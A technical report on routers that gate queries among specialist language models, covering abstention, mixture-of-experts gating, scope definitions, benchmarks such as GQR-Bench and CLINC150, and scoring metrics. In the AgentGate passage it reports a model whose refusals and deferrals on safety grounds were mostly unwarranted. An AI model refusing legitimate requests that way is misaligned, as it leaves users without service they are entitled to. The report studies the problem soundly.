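# Routers as scope gates in systems of specialist models

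## What a scope gate does in a system of specialist models

A system of specialist models answers queries with several narrow models instead of one general model. Each specialist handles a bounded set of tasks, such as questions about law or medicine. Users seldom know which model suits their question, so the system needs a router, or dispatcher, to receive every query first and decide which specialist gets it. Some routers, called scope gates in this report, also turn away queries that belong to no specialist.

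A specialist's scope is the set of queries its builders want it to receive. Its competence is the set it answers correctly, and the two can differ. A legal model may have all of law as its scope and still give wrong answers on maritime insurance. It may also answer some history questions correctly, although they are outside its scope.

People usually build such systems to save money, because a small model can handle an easy query for much less than a large one. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which routing cut the use of large models by up to 40% without loss of quality. But that reduction came from sorting queries by difficulty, and a system that divides them by subject may not achieve the same reduction.

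The other common argument is that specialist models are more reliable. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a narrow model is easier to test because it faces fewer kinds of input and has clearer standards of success. It adds that repairing one specialist leaves the others untouched, whereas retraining a general model in one area can make it worse in another. It is a position paper that relies heavily on analogies from economics and biology, and several of its authors have an interest in the conclusion because they work at Martian, a company that sells routing. The router it proposes also splits a query into parts for different models, so it would usually be called an orchestrator.

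An operator may also want to limit what the whole system can do. If none of the specialists can write malware, the system can't either, however badly the router performs. Quirke and colleagues offer this kind of control through an approved set of models, but their set includes generalists as well as specialists. If the system includes a general model, or a "specialist" that is really a general model with narrow instructions, the limit depends on how well the router performs.

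### One query, three specialists

A system might have three specialist models, for law, finance and health. Šléher and colleagues built GQR-Bench, a test for routers, around these three fields. They define the router's task as placing each new query in one of the fields or concluding that it belongs to none of them. The developers have training examples for each field but no examples of anything else, because nobody can collect in advance every kind of query that falls outside the three fields.

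Suppose a tenant asks, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" Before any specialist receives the query, the router scores how well it fits each field. If law scores highest and the router forwards the query to the legal model, the routing is correct. But "deposit" is also a banking word, so a router that relies on vocabulary may misroute the query to the finance model. The router may also refuse the query because no field fits well enough. This is a false rejection, since the legal model could have answered it.

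Another user asks how to stop a neural network from overfitting. This is an unmatched query, meaning it is outside the scope of every specialist in the system. If the router forwards it to any of the three specialists, that is a false acceptance.

| | Router picks law | Router picks finance or health | Router refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's question (in scope for law) | correct routing | misrouting | false rejection |
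| Neural-network question (unmatched) | false acceptance | false acceptance | correct abstention |

The hard cases are near-scope queries, which fall outside every specialist's scope but resemble in-scope queries in topic or wording. For example, if the health specialist covers only people, a question about a dog's kidney tablets is a near-scope query.

GQR-Bench counts a rejected in-scope query as an error. A follow-up paper, *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2026), describes two harms: an unsafe query may reach a specialist, or a legitimate one may get no service. A test has to count both, because a router can avoid all false acceptances by refusing everything, or all false rejections by forwarding everything. GQR-Bench therefore combines the accuracy on in-scope queries, $a$, and the accuracy on unmatched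 ones, $b$, by their harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. A router that refuses everything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so it scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, came close to this extreme, rejecting 99.97% of the unmatched queries but routing only 18.11% of the valid ones correctly.

### Selection and abstention

The router in this example decides which specialist fits the query best, which is called selection. It can also decide that none fits and send the query to no specialist, which is called abstention. The router outcome that represents abstention is its reject option. Whatever handles the query after that is the fallback, which can be a refusal message, a question back to the user, a person or another model.

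A router selects a specialist by comparing the specialists' scores with each other, but it decides whether to abstain by comparing the highest score with a fixed threshold. Suppose it scores each field separately between 0 and 1. The tenant's question gets 0.9 for law, 0.3 for finance and 0.1 for health, while the neural-network question gets 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Law scores highest on both, so the router needs a threshold, say 0.5, to tell that law fits the tenant's question but is only the least bad match for the neural-network question.

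A router is a scope gate if it can abstain, meaning that it can decline to forward a query that matches none of the specialists. A router that can only select sends every such query to some specialist, so its false acceptance rate is 100% however well it selects.

### The gating network inside a mixture-of-experts model

Many large language models contain a component that is also called a router but does a different job. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain small sub-networks, called experts, and a learned gating network that assigns each expert a weight. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) introduced the scheme in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* as a way to train many separate networks, each on its own share of the training cases. Their system divided a vowel-recognition task into parts that very simple networks could solve.

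For each input the gating network computes a score $s_i$ for every expert $i$ and converts the $n$ scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce, $y = \sum_i g_i y_i$.

The gate and the experts learn together. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan describe a training procedure that first estimates, for each example, the probability that each expert generated the right answer. It then shifts the gate's weights towards those probabilities and corrects each expert in proportion to its own. Usually one expert has nearly all the probability, so only that expert learns much from the example, and it becomes more likely to have the highest probability on similar ones. One of their simulations had three experts and two tasks, identifying an object on a simulated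 retina and locating it. A single-layer network could handle the locating task, and the single-layer expert always ended up with it, though nobody had assigned it.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) scaled this up to thousands of experts in a layer by adding top-k choice. The gate keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity before the softmax, so the other experts get a weight of exactly zero and the computer need not run them. The gate chooses again at every position in the text, so a single sentence can pass through many combinations of experts. Back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, trains the gate and experts together. Without a correction, the gate tends to choose the same few experts, which then improve fastest and receive even more of the input. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a penalty that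 pushes the gate towards using all experts equally.

The gate cannot reject an input, because its weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. With three experts, at least one always gets a weight of a third or more. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10, about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If low scores for every expert meant that an input suited none of them, the softmax would erase that information. Top-k selection does not restore it, because the gate takes the $k$ highest-scoring experts however low their scores are. Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* that standard gating of this type assigns exactly $k$ experts to every token (a word or piece of a word), regardless of how much information the token carries.

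Two mechanisms let tokens skip experts, but neither tests whether a query is in scope. Kilian and colleagues add "null experts", which output zero and require no computation, and train the gate to send them part of the load. In their models, which handle images and text, the gate learned to send image tokens there more often than text tokens, and in one comparison the image share of the computation fell from 74% to 36%. This saves computation on uninformative input. A token sent only to null experts effectively bypasses that layer, as *AdaMoE* (2024) explains, but the rest of the model still processes it. Tokens can also go unprocessed because their experts are full, regardless of the query's subject. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that, with hundreds of experts, this happened to up to about a quarter of tokens in some layers.

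Unlike the three specialists, the "experts" in these models mostly don't divide the work by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the report on an open model of this kind, found no obvious assignment of experts by topic. The model used very similar mixtures of experts for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts, but it always sent indentation in computer code to the same experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in the deeper layers that carry out precise operations, such as closing a bracket in a formula, on text from any field.

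*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) measures the mismatch. For each expert, the study took the 20 internal features of the model that best predicted when the gate would choose that expert, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject should have all 20 in one group. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, both open models, while random assignment would give about 16.6. The experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but far less than a label such as "law" would imply. The grouping relies on machine-written descriptions of the features, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

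Joint training explains much of this, since it rewards any division of labour that lowers the error, whether or not people would recognise it. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proved for a simplified classification problem that the random starting weights determine which cluster of data each expert specialises in. A different training rule can produce groups of experts that follow subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject then lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with about ten in a standard model. Even with this rule, the gate must still select at least one expert.

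### A dispatcher in front of separate models

A dispatcher routes whole queries among complete models, each able to answer alone. Their builders may have trained them at different times, on different data, without any dispatcher in mind. Because the dispatcher does not have to blend their outputs into a weighted sum, it can choose none of them. *Towards a Universal Gating Network for Mixtures of Experts* (Chen, Chua and Maul, 2020) studies gates for experts that already exist, and one of its designs gives each expert its own gate with a yes-or-no output. The paper uses this design to pick one expert, but the gates can also all return "no", which a softmax cannot do. The design requires every expert to run on every input, because the gates read the experts' internal activity.

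Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built an early system of this type for recognising images. They first trained a general model on 15,000 classes, then 61 specialists, each on 300 classes that the general model tended to confuse, such as kinds of bridge. Each specialist put everything else into a single "dustbin" class. The specialists trained independently and in parallel, which Hinton and colleagues contrast with a mixture of experts, where each expert's training set keeps changing as the others learn. The general model's first guess about a new image determined which specialists ran. Overall accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.1%. The general model was kept to answer by itself for classes that no specialist covered, which accounted for about half of the test images.

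Anyone who puts a dispatcher in front of specialists therefore has to ask how, and how often, queries reach a model that isn't competent to answer them, and how general the dispatcher itself must be. It has to recognise a question about neural networks, or dogs, well enough to know that it belongs to none of the three specialists. In the system that Hinton and colleagues built, the model that chose the specialists was the only one trained on everything.

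## Defining each specialist's scope and building the test set

A router can refuse a query that no specialist covers only if its builders have decided where each specialist's scope ends. They can define that scope by naming a subject, pointing to the specialist's training data, listing the exact requests it accepts, or measuring which queries it answers correctly. The choice determines what the router must compute for every query.

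### Subject labels and training data

A subject label such as "law" is the easiest scope definition to write. To apply it, the gate needs a classifier that assigns a subject to each query, and these classifiers can be accurate. In a LessWrong post about confining language models to one field, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues used MMLU exam questions to train simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small Llama 3.2 models. The best classifiers separated science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions from the rest more than 90% of the time.

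Many queries have two subjects. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, trained a gate on news stories labelled "Business" and examined the "Sci/Tech" stories it accepted most confidently. Most were financial news, often about technology companies, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. A gate trained on Sci/Tech stories made the opposite error, accepting Business stories about software releases and phone networks. These count as false acceptances, but a person sorting the stories might agree with the gate. A better classifier can't fix this, because the labels themselves overlap. The builders have to decide, for example, whether a question about inheritance tax belongs to law, finance or both.

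Builders can do without subject labels by defining the scope as whatever resembles the specialist's training examples. The gate then has to compute how far a new query is from those examples. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers by which a language model represents the query, $\mu$ is the average over the training examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. A deviation counts for more in directions where the examples vary little. The gate rejects the query if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

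*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries sorted into 77 intents, or things a customer may want. It treated 38 intents as in scope and the other 39 as unmatched. The gate rejected only 18% of the unmatched queries, but it rejected all 500 rewordings of in-scope queries, which it should have accepted. Another language model had written these rewordings so as to keep the meaning. Two other measures of resemblance also failed, rejecting 12% and 9% of the unmatched queries but 89% and 73% of the rewordings. The gate may have been reacting partly to the style of machine-written text. Even so, distance from the training data depends on how a query is worded as well as on what it asks.

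### Contracts and measured competence

A typed contract names an action, the inputs it requires and the values it permits. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (Lee, 2026) uses contracts for an assistant that can perform 70 actions on a user's device. Each contract specifies the inputs and their types, which inputs are compulsory and whether the action changes anything. The gate has to turn the query into an action with its inputs and then check them against the contract. The check is exact, and if the action is clear but a compulsory input is missing, the router can ask for it instead of accepting or refusing the query.

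Turning the query into an action is the weak step, because the check covers only the form of the result. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that called specialists as if they were ordinary software tools. Every output was correctly formatted, but the model chose the right kind of action only 24% of the time. About three-quarters of its escalations, in which it refused or deferred requests on grounds such as safety, were unwarranted. The AgentGate router, built on the same model, picks the kind of action before filling in the inputs, and it chose the right kind 94% of the time. Lee similarly reports that, in an earlier study, forcing a model to follow the tools' grammar repaired malformed calls but didn't improve the choice of tool.

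A query can satisfy any of these definitions and still be too hard for the specialist. The two Llama models that Delcourt and colleagues used answered only 33% and 48% of the MMLU science and engineering questions correctly, when guessing among the four options would yield 25%. If either were the science specialist, a gate that recognised science perfectly would still send it questions it mostly gets wrong.

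Builders can therefore define the scope as the specialist's measured competence. They run the specialist on queries with known answers and train the gate to estimate how likely the specialist is to answer a new query correctly. This requires many marked answers, and the builders have to repeat the work whenever the specialist changes. The estimate may also fail on new queries. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) reports on an agent that answers business questions from a database, with and without a component that abstained or escalated based on calibrated confidence. The component raised the agent's score from 0.725 to 0.738 on the validation questions but lowered it from 0.562 to 0.537 on the test questions. The share of given answers that were correct rose from 0.929 to 1.000, but the component also withheld answers that would have been right. The difference on the test questions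 is well within the margin of error, so the result shows only that the gain did not carry over.

Competence is also a poor way to define scope when an operator wants to limit what the system does. If the legal specialist is really a general model with narrow instructions, a gate based on competence would let most history questions through, and each improvement in the underlying model would widen the scope. It's safer to state the scope separately and measure competence inside it. The specialist may then receive only queries within its scope, and the operator can use the measurements to decide which of those to trust it with.

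### Formal inputs and free text

Some specialists learn from procedurally generated data, where a program writes both the questions and the answers. For a specialist that writes dates out in words, the program might pick a day between 1900 and 2099, print the question "2024-02-29" and produce the answer "29 February 2024". A string is in the specialist's scope if the program could have produced it, which the builders can test using the program's rules. This definition needs no labelled examples or threshold.

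In computer security, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that the valid inputs to a program should form a language simple enough for a parser to recognise completely. This approach is called LANGSEC, and its slogan is "Full Recognition Before Processing". A parser is sound if it accepts only strings in the language and complete if it accepts all of them. For a scope gate, soundness rules out false acceptances and completeness rules out false rejections, provided that the language matches the intended scope. The paper gives SQL injection as an example of a mismatch, since the attacker's command is valid for the database by itself but not for the database's role in the larger application.

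Three queries to the date specialist show how far an exact check can go.

The parser accepts the query "2024-02-29" after confirming that the string has the right pattern, that the month exists and that 2024 was a leap year. It rejects "2023-02-29", which has the same pattern, because 2023 had no February 29.

**"Write out the last day of February 2024"** asks for the same thing, but the generator never produces such sentences, so the parser rejects it. If the builders meant the scope to include every request of this kind, that is a false rejection. To accept it, the router needs another component, probably a language model, to rewrite the sentence as 2024-02-29. The parser can check that the rewritten date exists, but not that it is the date the user meant. If a user types "03/04/2024", the component may produce 3 April or 4 March, and the parser will accept either.

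**"It was 25 October 1917 in Russia. What date was that in our calendar?"** Russia still used the Julian calendar, which was 13 days behind, so the answer is 7 November. This is a near-scope query because the specialist cannot convert between calendars. But the language model may rewrite the date as 1917-10-25, which the parser accepts, and the specialist then returns "25 October 1917". The rewriting removes the detail that put the query out of scope. The builders could add a required "calendar" input with "Gregorian" as its only permitted value, but this works only if the language model fills it in correctly.

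An exact check is therefore most useful when the input comes from another program or a form, such as a date picker. For questions that people type, the gate also depends on how well the language model rewrites them, which the builders can learn only by testing.

### What the test set contains

The system with specialists in law, finance and health needs at least these kinds of test query:

| Kind of query | Example | Correct outcome |
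|---|---|---|
| In scope, familiar wording | "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" | law |
| In scope, reworded | "I moved out in May and still haven't seen the money I put down on the flat." | law |
| Far unmatched | "Who composed *The Magic Flute*?" | refuse |
| Near-scope | "How often should my dog take his kidney tablets?" | refuse |
| Overlap between specialists | "Do I owe tax on the house my aunt left me?" | law or finance |
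| In scope but too hard | "Who bears the loss if the crew throws cargo overboard to save the ship?" | law, or refuse if competence defines the scope |

When a query fits more than one specialist, the test set should list every acceptable one, since otherwise the test will count reasonable choices as misrouting. Queries that are too hard for their specialist need a separate label, which the builders can assign by running the specialist on them. If the legal model then gives a wrong answer about the cargo, the builders can tell whether the router or the specialist caused the error.

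Near-scope queries take the most work to collect. One way to get them is to hold out some of the intents in an existing dataset. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, trained their classifier on 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents and used the rest as unknown queries in the test. Because both groups come from the same dataset, differences in style give the classifier less help in telling them apart. But the held-out intents are chosen at random, so some may not be close to any of the intents used for training.

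Builders can better control how close the queries are by writing them in pairs, for example one about a person's kidney tablets and one about a dog's. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this for AI agents, with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair and hold back on the other. In 36.9% of the pairs, the reason to hold back appears only while the agent is working, in the output of a tool or the state of its environment. A gate that sees only the query can't catch those cases, so a router's test set should leave them out or count them separately.

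People also have to check the labels, since only about 69% of the queries collected as out-of-scope for CLINC150, a widely used dataset of 150 intents, were actually out of scope. Unintended clues can also spoil the test. Lee wrote 600 requests in Korean and English and found that length alone distinguished reworded in-scope requests from unmatched ones better than a gate that combined length with six search scores. Lee attributes this partly to how the requests were written and doesn't treat length as a usable signal. Builders can check their own test by measuring how well a trivial feature, such as the number of characters, separates in-scope requests from out-of-scope ones.

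Each kind of query needs its own score. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, a small agent with added rules and a larger model without them both scored 0.500 on 32 standard questions. On 16 unanswerable questions, the small agent scored 0.438 and the larger model scored zero. A test with only standard questions would have shown no difference between them. The study also included eight adversarial questions, but every system scored 1.000 on them, so they couldn't be used to rank the systems.

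### Scoring the router

Suppose the test has $N_{in}$ in-scope queries, of which the router sends $C$ to an acceptable specialist, and $N_{out}$ unmatched queries, of which it sends $F$ to some specialist. The basic measures are

$$\text{in-scope accuracy } a = \frac{C}{N_{in}}, \qquad \text{rejection accuracy } b = \frac{N_{out}-F}{N_{out}},$$

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{F}{N_{out}} = 1-b.$$

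The harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$ again combines them into one score. Both misrouting and false rejection lower in-scope accuracy, so it's worth reporting each separately as well.

The table below compares three invented routers on 600 in-scope and 400 unmatched queries. The first refuses every query. The second forwards every query and picks the right specialist for 540 of the in-scope ones. The third sends 510 in-scope queries to the right specialist and 30 to the wrong one, and refuses the other 60 along with 300 of the unmatched queries.

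| | Refuses everything | Forwards everything | Working router |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| False rejection rate | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rejection accuracy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| False acceptance rate | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Share of all queries handled correctly | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

A router that refuses every query can get a misleadingly high overall accuracy, because the share of queries it handles correctly depends on the mix of in-scope and unmatched queries. GQR-Bench has 9,000 in-scope and 13,457 unmatched test queries, so this router would score 59.9%.

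Some published results cover only out-of-scope inputs. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gave language models documents that belonged to none of a dataset's 16 categories. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37.2% and 64.2% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3.1% and 20.1%. The study did not measure how often the models rejected documents that did belong, so the first two models may be better gates, or they may just reject more documents whether or not they belong.

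Many studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the gate's scores separate the two groups before anyone sets a threshold. It is the probability that a random in-scope query gets a higher score than a random unmatched one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{in}N_{out}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{in}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{out}}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right),$$

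where $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the scores of the in-scope and unmatched queries, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

A router that refuses every query has an AUC of 0.5 if it gives them all the same score, but it can have a good AUC if the problem is a badly chosen threshold. Suppose two in-scope queries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unmatched ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an in-scope query with an unmatched one, and the in-scope query scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. It is still 0.75 if the threshold is 0.95 and the router refuses all four queries.

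A high AUC can also hide a high rate of rejected valid queries. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a gate based on the model's highest softmax probability had an AUC of 0.91 on travel requests, but catching 95% of the unmatched queries would have meant rejecting 41% of the valid ones. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the router picks the right specialist. It is useful for comparing gates during development, but the final judgement should rest on the error rates at the threshold the router will use.

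### Why near-scope queries need their own score

Evidence from 2026 suggests that out-of-scope queries are harder to reject the closer they are to a gate's scope. Li and colleagues' gate for film-review sentences, using the Mahalanobis distance, rejected all the text from a translation dataset. A gate for travel requests rejected 92% of banking requests. The gate for 38 banking intents rejected 18% of queries with other banking intents.

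In one exception to this pattern, a gate for newsgroup posts rejected none of the sentences from MNLI, a dataset for testing logical inference, although the two sources differ in both subject and task. The gate's AUC was 0.84, so the MNLI sentences tended to look less familiar than the posts, but not by enough to cross the rejection threshold.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared near and far queries with a standard method that measures how much more probable a text becomes after a model has trained on in-scope examples. For far queries, with newsgroup posts as the scope and four unrelated datasets as the unmatched queries, the AUC was at least 0.99 every time. For near queries, which came from the same dataset as the in-scope ones, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. The highest values came from requests to a voice assistant, where music, books and films were in scope and weather and restaurant bookings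 were not. Queries from one dataset can evidently be easy to tell apart, so a study that reports "near" results should describe how close the unmatched queries were to the scope.

A gate that accepts in-scope queries in unfamiliar wording is likely to accept more near-scope queries too. Lee's gate based on search scores had an AUC of 0.959 when the in-scope requests used words close to the catalogue's descriptions and 0.697 when they were reworded. The AUC for all requests together was 0.831, which describes neither group well.

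The mix of unmatched queries can therefore change a router's score even when the router stays the same. Suppose half of the 400 unmatched queries in the invented test are far and half are near-scope, and the working router rejects 98% of the far ones and 52% of the near ones. Its rejection accuracy is then 0.75 and its harmonic mean is 0.80, as in the table. With 350 far queries and 50 near ones, those scores would rise to 0.92 and 0.88. About 84% of the unmatched queries in GQR-Bench come from collections of toxic, offensive or hateful text, most of which is probably far from law, finance and health. A high score on that benchmark is good evidence that a router can reject such text, but weak evidence that it would reject the question about the dog.

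## Deciding whether any specialist applies and which one

A router can rank the specialists correctly and still forward a query that it should refuse. For example, a router for law, finance and health correctly ranks health first for a question about a dog's kidney tablets, but the health specialist shouldn't receive that question. Improving the ranking won't help, since health would still come first.

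Selection and abstention also have different requirements for scores. For selection, the scores only have to rank the specialists correctly for each query. Abstention uses the same threshold for every query, so a given score must mean the same for a short question as for a long one. Keyword search scores often don't meet this requirement, because they add up points for each word that the query shares with a specialist's description. Suppose "Can I sue?" scores 3 for law and 0 for the other fields, while a long question about a neural network's loss and learning rate scores 7 for finance. Law is the right choice for the first query, but any threshold that accepts it also wrongly accepts finance for the second.

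*Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case, a network that stores users' requests and retrieves the intent that best matches each one. Its recall on CLINC150 was 0.78, but its match confidence separated in-scope from out-of-scope requests with an AUC of only 0.513, about the same as guessing.

Lee cites an independent rewrite of Needle 2, a very small model for calling software tools. Needle 2 has one part for choosing a tool and another for judging whether any tool applies, but the rewrite, made for a microcontroller, left out the second part. Its developers report that it still named the right tool 90.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the original software, and they list as a limitation that it "will not decline".

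### Two reasons to refuse a query

A router may refuse a query because it can't tell which specialist fits, or because the query belongs to none of them. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best possible rule for a router that faces both problems. It should reject a query $x$ when

$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\left(1-\max_y P_{in}(y\mid x)\right)+c_{out}\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)}>c_{in}.$$

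Here the penalty is $c_{in}$ for rejecting an in-scope query, $c_{out}$ for accepting an unmatched one, and $1-c_{in}-c_{out}$ for misrouting. $P_{in}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that specialist $y$ is the right one if the query is in scope, so the first term grows as the router becomes less sure of its selection. The ratio $P_{out}(x)/P_{in}(x)$ measures how common queries like $x$ are among unmatched queries relative to in-scope ones.

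With $c_{in}=0.2$ and $c_{out}=0.3$, and with invented values for the rest, three earlier examples come out as follows.

| Query | Highest specialist probability | $P_{out}/P_{in}$ | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord and deposit | 0.90 (law) | 0.1 | 0.08 | accept |
| Tax on an inherited house | 0.50 (law or finance) | 0.1 | 0.28 | reject |
| Dog's kidney tablets | 0.95 (health) | 3 | 0.93 | reject |

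The router assigns higher confidence to its selection for the dog query than for the deposit query, but refusing the dog query is still correct. It refuses the tax question only because it can't choose between two specialists. If either specialist is suitable, the builders should count both as correct, and the router then has no reason to refuse.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) arrived at the same two quantities and proved that, without assumptions about the queries, no method can be guaranteed to learn a near-optimal rule from in-scope examples alone. Their method adds to those examples an unlabelled mixture of in-scope and unmatched queries. An operator could probably take such a mixture from live traffic, which would be much cheaper than labelling unmatched queries by hand.

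### Three designs

The simplest way to add a reject option is to treat "none of these" as another class. The builders collect queries that fit no specialist, label them "none" and train a classifier on four classes instead of three. For a new query, the classifier gives each class a probability, and the router abstains if "none" has the highest.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that a perfectly trained classifier of this kind outputs the probability that a query is unmatched. That probability is the best possible score for rejection if the unmatched queries in training resemble those in use. They often won't, because the unmatched class has to cover dogs, operas, neural networks and everything else users may ask about. If the builders collected mostly general-knowledge questions, training does little to make the classifier put the dog in that class.

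A second design keeps the classifier at three classes and trains it only on in-scope queries. If the highest of the three probabilities is above a threshold, the router forwards the query to the corresponding specialist, and otherwise it abstains. Builders can add a threshold to a classifier they already have, and they need unmatched queries only to choose its value.

But the threshold tests only how confident the router is in its selection. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri) gives a simple case where that isn't enough. Inputs lie along a line, and the classifier gives one label to those left of a point θ and another to those right of it, with more confidence the further an input is from θ. A threshold on confidence therefore always refuses a band centred on θ. If the inputs to refuse are all those left of some other point, no threshold can pick them out, because the classifier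 is highly confident about those far to the left. The dog question poses a similar problem because it is far from the boundary between health and law.

The third design puts a gate before the selector to classify each query as in or out of scope. The router sends out-of-scope queries directly to the fallback and passes in-scope queries to the selector, which must choose one of the three specialists. The builders can train the gate on both kinds of query or on in-scope queries alone.

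Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, train theirs on in-scope queries. A small language model converts each training query into a list of 384 numbers, and the method sorts the queries for each intent into two clusters. It then draws a boundary around each cluster's centre $c$, with a radius $r_c$ equal to the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For a new query, the gate computes

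$$s(x)=\min_c \frac{d(x,c)}{r_c},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the centre, and rejects the query if $s(x)>1$, meaning that it lies outside every boundary. Xu and colleagues did use some unmatched queries to set the multiple.

A gate that runs before selection can't detect when the selector has no clear choice between two specialists. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that builders therefore typically use such gates only to refuse unfamiliar inputs. A router that should also refuse ambiguous inputs needs a further check after selection.

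### CLINC150 and what has improved since

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, compared all three designs on CLINC150, a dataset they built for this purpose. It has 22,500 in-scope queries, 150 for each of 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the two are similar in style. Some out-of-scope queries are failed attempts at in-scope ones, and others are plausible requests to an assistant, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The test set has 1,000 of the out-of-scope queries, and the standard training set has only 100.

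The strongest in-scope classifier was BERT, a language model that Larson and colleagues fine-tuned on the data. They reported out-of-scope recall, which is the same as rejection accuracy.

| Design (BERT) | Unmatched queries in training | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Reject class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
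| Separate gate, reduced in-scope data | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate gate, Wikipedia sentences added | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

BERT chose the right intent about 96% of the time but accepted between 41% and 60% of the queries that matched no intent, depending on the design and the data. Rasa NLU, open-source software for building assistants, had the best rejection accuracy of any classifier, at 66.0%, and an in-scope accuracy of 90.9%.

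Adding unmatched training queries clearly helped the reject class, and removing in-scope queries also helped it for most classifiers. Halving the in-scope training data raised the rejection accuracy of fastText, a simple word-based classifier, from 9.7% to 23.2%. Larson and colleagues conclude that the proportion of unmatched queries matters. Results with the threshold were less predictable, and Rasa's rejection accuracy fell from 31.2% to 1.0% when the training set shrank.

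The separate gate did worse than the reject class when both were trained with the same 250 unmatched queries, but the rest of its training data put it at a disadvantage. To balance in-scope and unmatched examples, Larson and colleagues trained one version of the gate on only 1,000 of the 15,000 in-scope queries. For the other, they added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as unmatched examples. These sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so that gate could do well in training just by recognising their style.

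Fine-tuned classifiers of this type have hardly improved at rejection since 2019. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a reject class on the version of CLINC150 with 250 unmatched training queries. Its in-scope accuracy was 96.0% and its rejection accuracy was 58.1%, almost the same as BERT's.

Large language models have improved the detection of out-of-scope queries. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", with no training examples, and it rejected 85.6% of the queries that matched no intent. Its in-scope accuracy was lower, at 89.2%, but the harmonic mean of the two rates was 87%, compared with 72% for RoBERTa.

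Some of this gain may come from Claude Haiku refusing more queries overall. Judging by the published figures, it refused about 160 of the 4,500 valid queries, while RoBERTa refused about 11. A RoBERTa router that refused as often would have caught more unmatched queries, but Rodrigues and Vas didn't test one. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so its queries may have been in Claude Haiku's training data.

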